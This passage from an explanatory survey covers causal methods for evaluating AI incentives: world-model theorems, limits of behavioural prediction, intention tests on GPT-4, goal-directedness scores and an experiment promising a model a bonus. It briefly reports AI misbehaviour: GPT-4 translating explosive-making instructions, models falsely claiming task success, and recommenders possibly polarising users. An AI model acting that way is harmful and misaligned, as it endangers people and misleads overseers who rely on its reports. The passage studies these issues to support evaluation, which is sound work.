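Carey's other main criticism is that graphical tests show whether an incentive can be present but not how strong it would be, which was the difficulty with the chatbot's penalty for ignoring a request to stop. Evaluators can't always measure the strength either, because all three main incentive definitions in the thesis compare outcomes that nobody can observe together. Carey suggests adding assumptions about independence or finding definitions that are easier to test. He also recommends that researchers start from a safety problem,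 such as keeping a system controllable, and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first and then look for applications.

### What a robust agent must have learned

One way to address the shortage of causal knowledge is to get it from the AI system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They also show how to recover this model from the agent's choices.

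The theorem concerns an agent that knows which change has occurred and has to choose well without retraining. Researchers tell the agent about different mixtures of changes and note when its choice switches. The grade example shows how a switch reveals a causal fact. Suppose an optimal predictor sees nothing about individual students. It learns that with probability $p$ the authorities will send everyone to school 1, and that otherwise they will give everyone a poor grade. If a student sent to school 1 has a chance $q$ of a good grade, the predictor switches from "poor" to "good" when

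$$p \times q = 0.5.$$

If the switch comes at $p = 0.714$, $q$ is 0.7. The researchers can repeat the exercise while also setting every student's race. If the switch stays at 0.714 for both races, race has no effect on grades once the school is fixed. With enough such questions, they can recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects the utility.

An agent that is slightly worse than optimal reveals the same causal information less precisely. If the predictor's accuracy can be up to 0.05 below optimal, it might switch anywhere between $p = 0.679$ and $p = 0.75$, which puts $q$ between about 0.67 and 0.74. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss, and that the weakest causal links may be impossible to detect. They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two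 hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. It requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't see. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the utility by changing the environment. The original theorem therefore applies to the grade predictor, the standard fairness example, because its predictions don't alter anyone's grade. It doesn't apply to the recommender, the standard manipulation example, because the recommender's posts affect clicks by changing opinions.

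Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction could be lifted, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, obtains the same result "even under mediation". In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of such goals must have learned a model that predicts how its environment responds to its actions. Researchers can extract this model from the agent's policy, and it must become more accurate as the agent performs better or achieves more complex goals.

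### How much this helps an evaluator

Richens and Everitt present their theorem partly as a response to doubts that causal methods for safety and fairness are practical. These methods need causal knowledge, and if capable agents must have that knowledge, evaluators can hope to get it from the agents.

Carey replies that real systems are not fully general and can't respond well to every possible change, so they don't always have a complete causal model. Carey adds that even if a system has the knowledge, its overseers may be unable to extract it, because it is often spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights.

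The first reply is strong because there is no reason to expect a grade predictor trained only on past records to handle a reassignment of students to schools. The theorem implies that it often can't learn to, since the records may not determine which way the causal arrows point. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent robust to fewer changes would probably reveal only part of the causal structure.

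The second reply is weaker against the theorem itself, because the theorem's method uses only the agent's choices, not its weights. The method is hard to use in practice because it needs those choices under a vast number of precisely described changes. The evaluator also has to trust that the agent's answers match what it would do.

Carey suggests testing whether the most advanced agents contain causal models, as researchers have begun to do with board games. In one experiment that Richens and Everitt describe, a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello had formed an internal picture of the board. When researchers altered that picture, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the system had modeled the board, but a board is far simpler to model than the way posts affect opinions.

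### What ordinary behaviour leaves open

Evaluators usually see a system in only a few environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do in a new environment, given its behaviour in others and assuming that it acts on an internal model of the world. One of the proofs builds a model that matches every recorded interaction but gives extreme results in unrecorded cases.

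The same construction works for the grade predictor. In the records, half the students attend each school, and 70 per cent from school 1 and 40 per cent from school 0 earn good grades. Nobody has recorded how a student would do at the other school. A predictor whose internal model fits the records could therefore believe that sending everyone to school 1 would give

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.35 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.85$$

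of students a good grade. For school 0, the range is 0.20 to 0.70. The predictor might even believe that school 0 is better, and its ordinary predictions would look the same.

This result is compatible with the theorems about world models, which rely on observations of the agent's choices under many changes. It also limits how much a clean test record can add to a conclusion drawn from a diagram. If testers have only observed the system in ordinary conditions, they can't rule out that a mistaken belief will change its behaviour after release.

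### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that doesn't require access to a system's goals or beliefs. The evaluator guarantees an outcome that the system's behaviour would normally bring about. If the system then behaves differently, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. When researchers put the coin in front of the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right, it still ran to the end of the level, so the coin alone had not been its reason for going there. The agent trained on varied levels stopped heading for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

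They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023:

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.
- GPT-4 received the goal of making the user say "banana", and hinted at the fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, but not if the user had said "apple".
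- GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It aimed for "monkey" first, then moved on to "banana".
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, GPT-4 refused.

Read literally, the last result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the new wording may have changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. This problem affects any test that fixes an outcome by describing it to a language model, because the description can change more than the outcome.

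These are single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often GPT-4 has a given intention. The test also attributes intention very readily, since any system that adapts to a change can pass. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intention based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent acts optimally after every change and changes its policy only when it benefits from doing so.

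The test complements a diagram because intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. If the diagram shows an incentive to control users' opinions, the evaluator could compare how the recommender treats users whose opinions are still open and users who are already polarised. If it treats both the same way, polarising people is probably not its reason for choosing those posts, and the diagram's warning may be a false alarm for this version of the system. If the diagram shows no such incentive but the recommender changes its behaviour once a user is polarised, the evaluator should first rule out that it is just responding to new information about the user's tastes, then look for a missing arrow, a mistaken belief or a goal that differs from the reward.

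### Measuring goal-directedness

Behaviour can also show how strongly a system seems to pursue a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. So as not to assume that the system is perfect, they consider every level of success that it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision with $n$ options, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

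$$\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over those most random policies.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of doing so, and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always avoids it, because it is just as predictable. Doubling the value of the cheese leaves the scores unchanged.

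The score can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Take a one-move version of CoinRun in which the agent always goes right (an illustration):

| Where the coin is | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| equally often on either side | 0 | 0.69 |

We can tell which goal the agent learned only from its behaviour on the varied levels. Similarly, a recommender that shows everyone political posts might score highly for the goal "polarise users" even if it is only maximising predicted clicks.

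If the evaluator suspects that a recommender is changing preferences but doesn't know in which direction, they can calculate MacDermott and colleagues' score over a family of possible goals. If the incentive analysis flagged a variable, a low score for it across varied conditions would suggest a false alarm. If the analysis found that the system can affect a variable but has no incentive to control it, a high score would cast doubt on that finding. The score can't reveal an arrow missing from the causal model, because it also relies on a causal model and is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect in that model.

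A system can also fail at a goal because it lacks ability rather than motivation. Everitt and others address this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) by measuring a model's abilities on smaller tasks, then testing how fully it uses them in a larger one. They found that most models didn't use their abilities fully, and that encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. However, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An evaluator can avoid part of this dispute by reporting which changes altered the system's behaviour, without claiming to have found its true goal.

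### Offering an incentive in words

An apparently simpler test is to tell a system that it will be rewarded and see whether it behaves differently. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, did this with 60 office tasks that a program could mark automatically, such as finding a meeting time or combining facts from several documents. Su gave the model a neutral prompt in half the runs and, in the other half, told it that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Su also varied the resources. In one condition, a small model had a single attempt at each task. In the other, a larger model with more room to think took over the more valuable tasks, and the system checked every answer and allowed one retry. Su ran all 60 tasks under each of the four combinations of prompt and resources, for 240 runs in total.

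| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with promised bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | 90.0% correct | 86.7% correct |
| More resources, checking and a retry | 100% correct | 100% correct |

With the small model, the promise made no detectable difference (p = 0.62). Extra resources helped, mostly with scheduling, where the small model with the neutral prompt had completed 9 of the 15 tasks. They also raised the cost 4.8-fold, weighted by each model's price.

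The null result is weak evidence because the difference was only two tasks out of 60, and most kinds of task were so easy that there was little left to improve. The gain from extra resources is also weak evidence about incentives, since a larger model with a second attempt would do better whatever its objective. Su also reports large gains in a simulation, but the simulated agent responds to incentives because it was programmed to.

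A model that really valued the bonus would have had a reason to exaggerate its success. The experiment tested this prediction, and false claims of success appeared at most once in any set of 60 runs. Su notes that they might become more common in longer tasks where the agent controls its own reports.

A promise of a bonus in a prompt differs from the objective in an influence diagram because it changes the model's input, not the reward used to train it. If the promise doesn't change the model's behavior, an evaluator can reject a diagram that treats the bonus as the model's utility, but can't conclude that training left the model without an incentive. To test that, the developers would have to train versions of the model with different rewards and compare their behavior.
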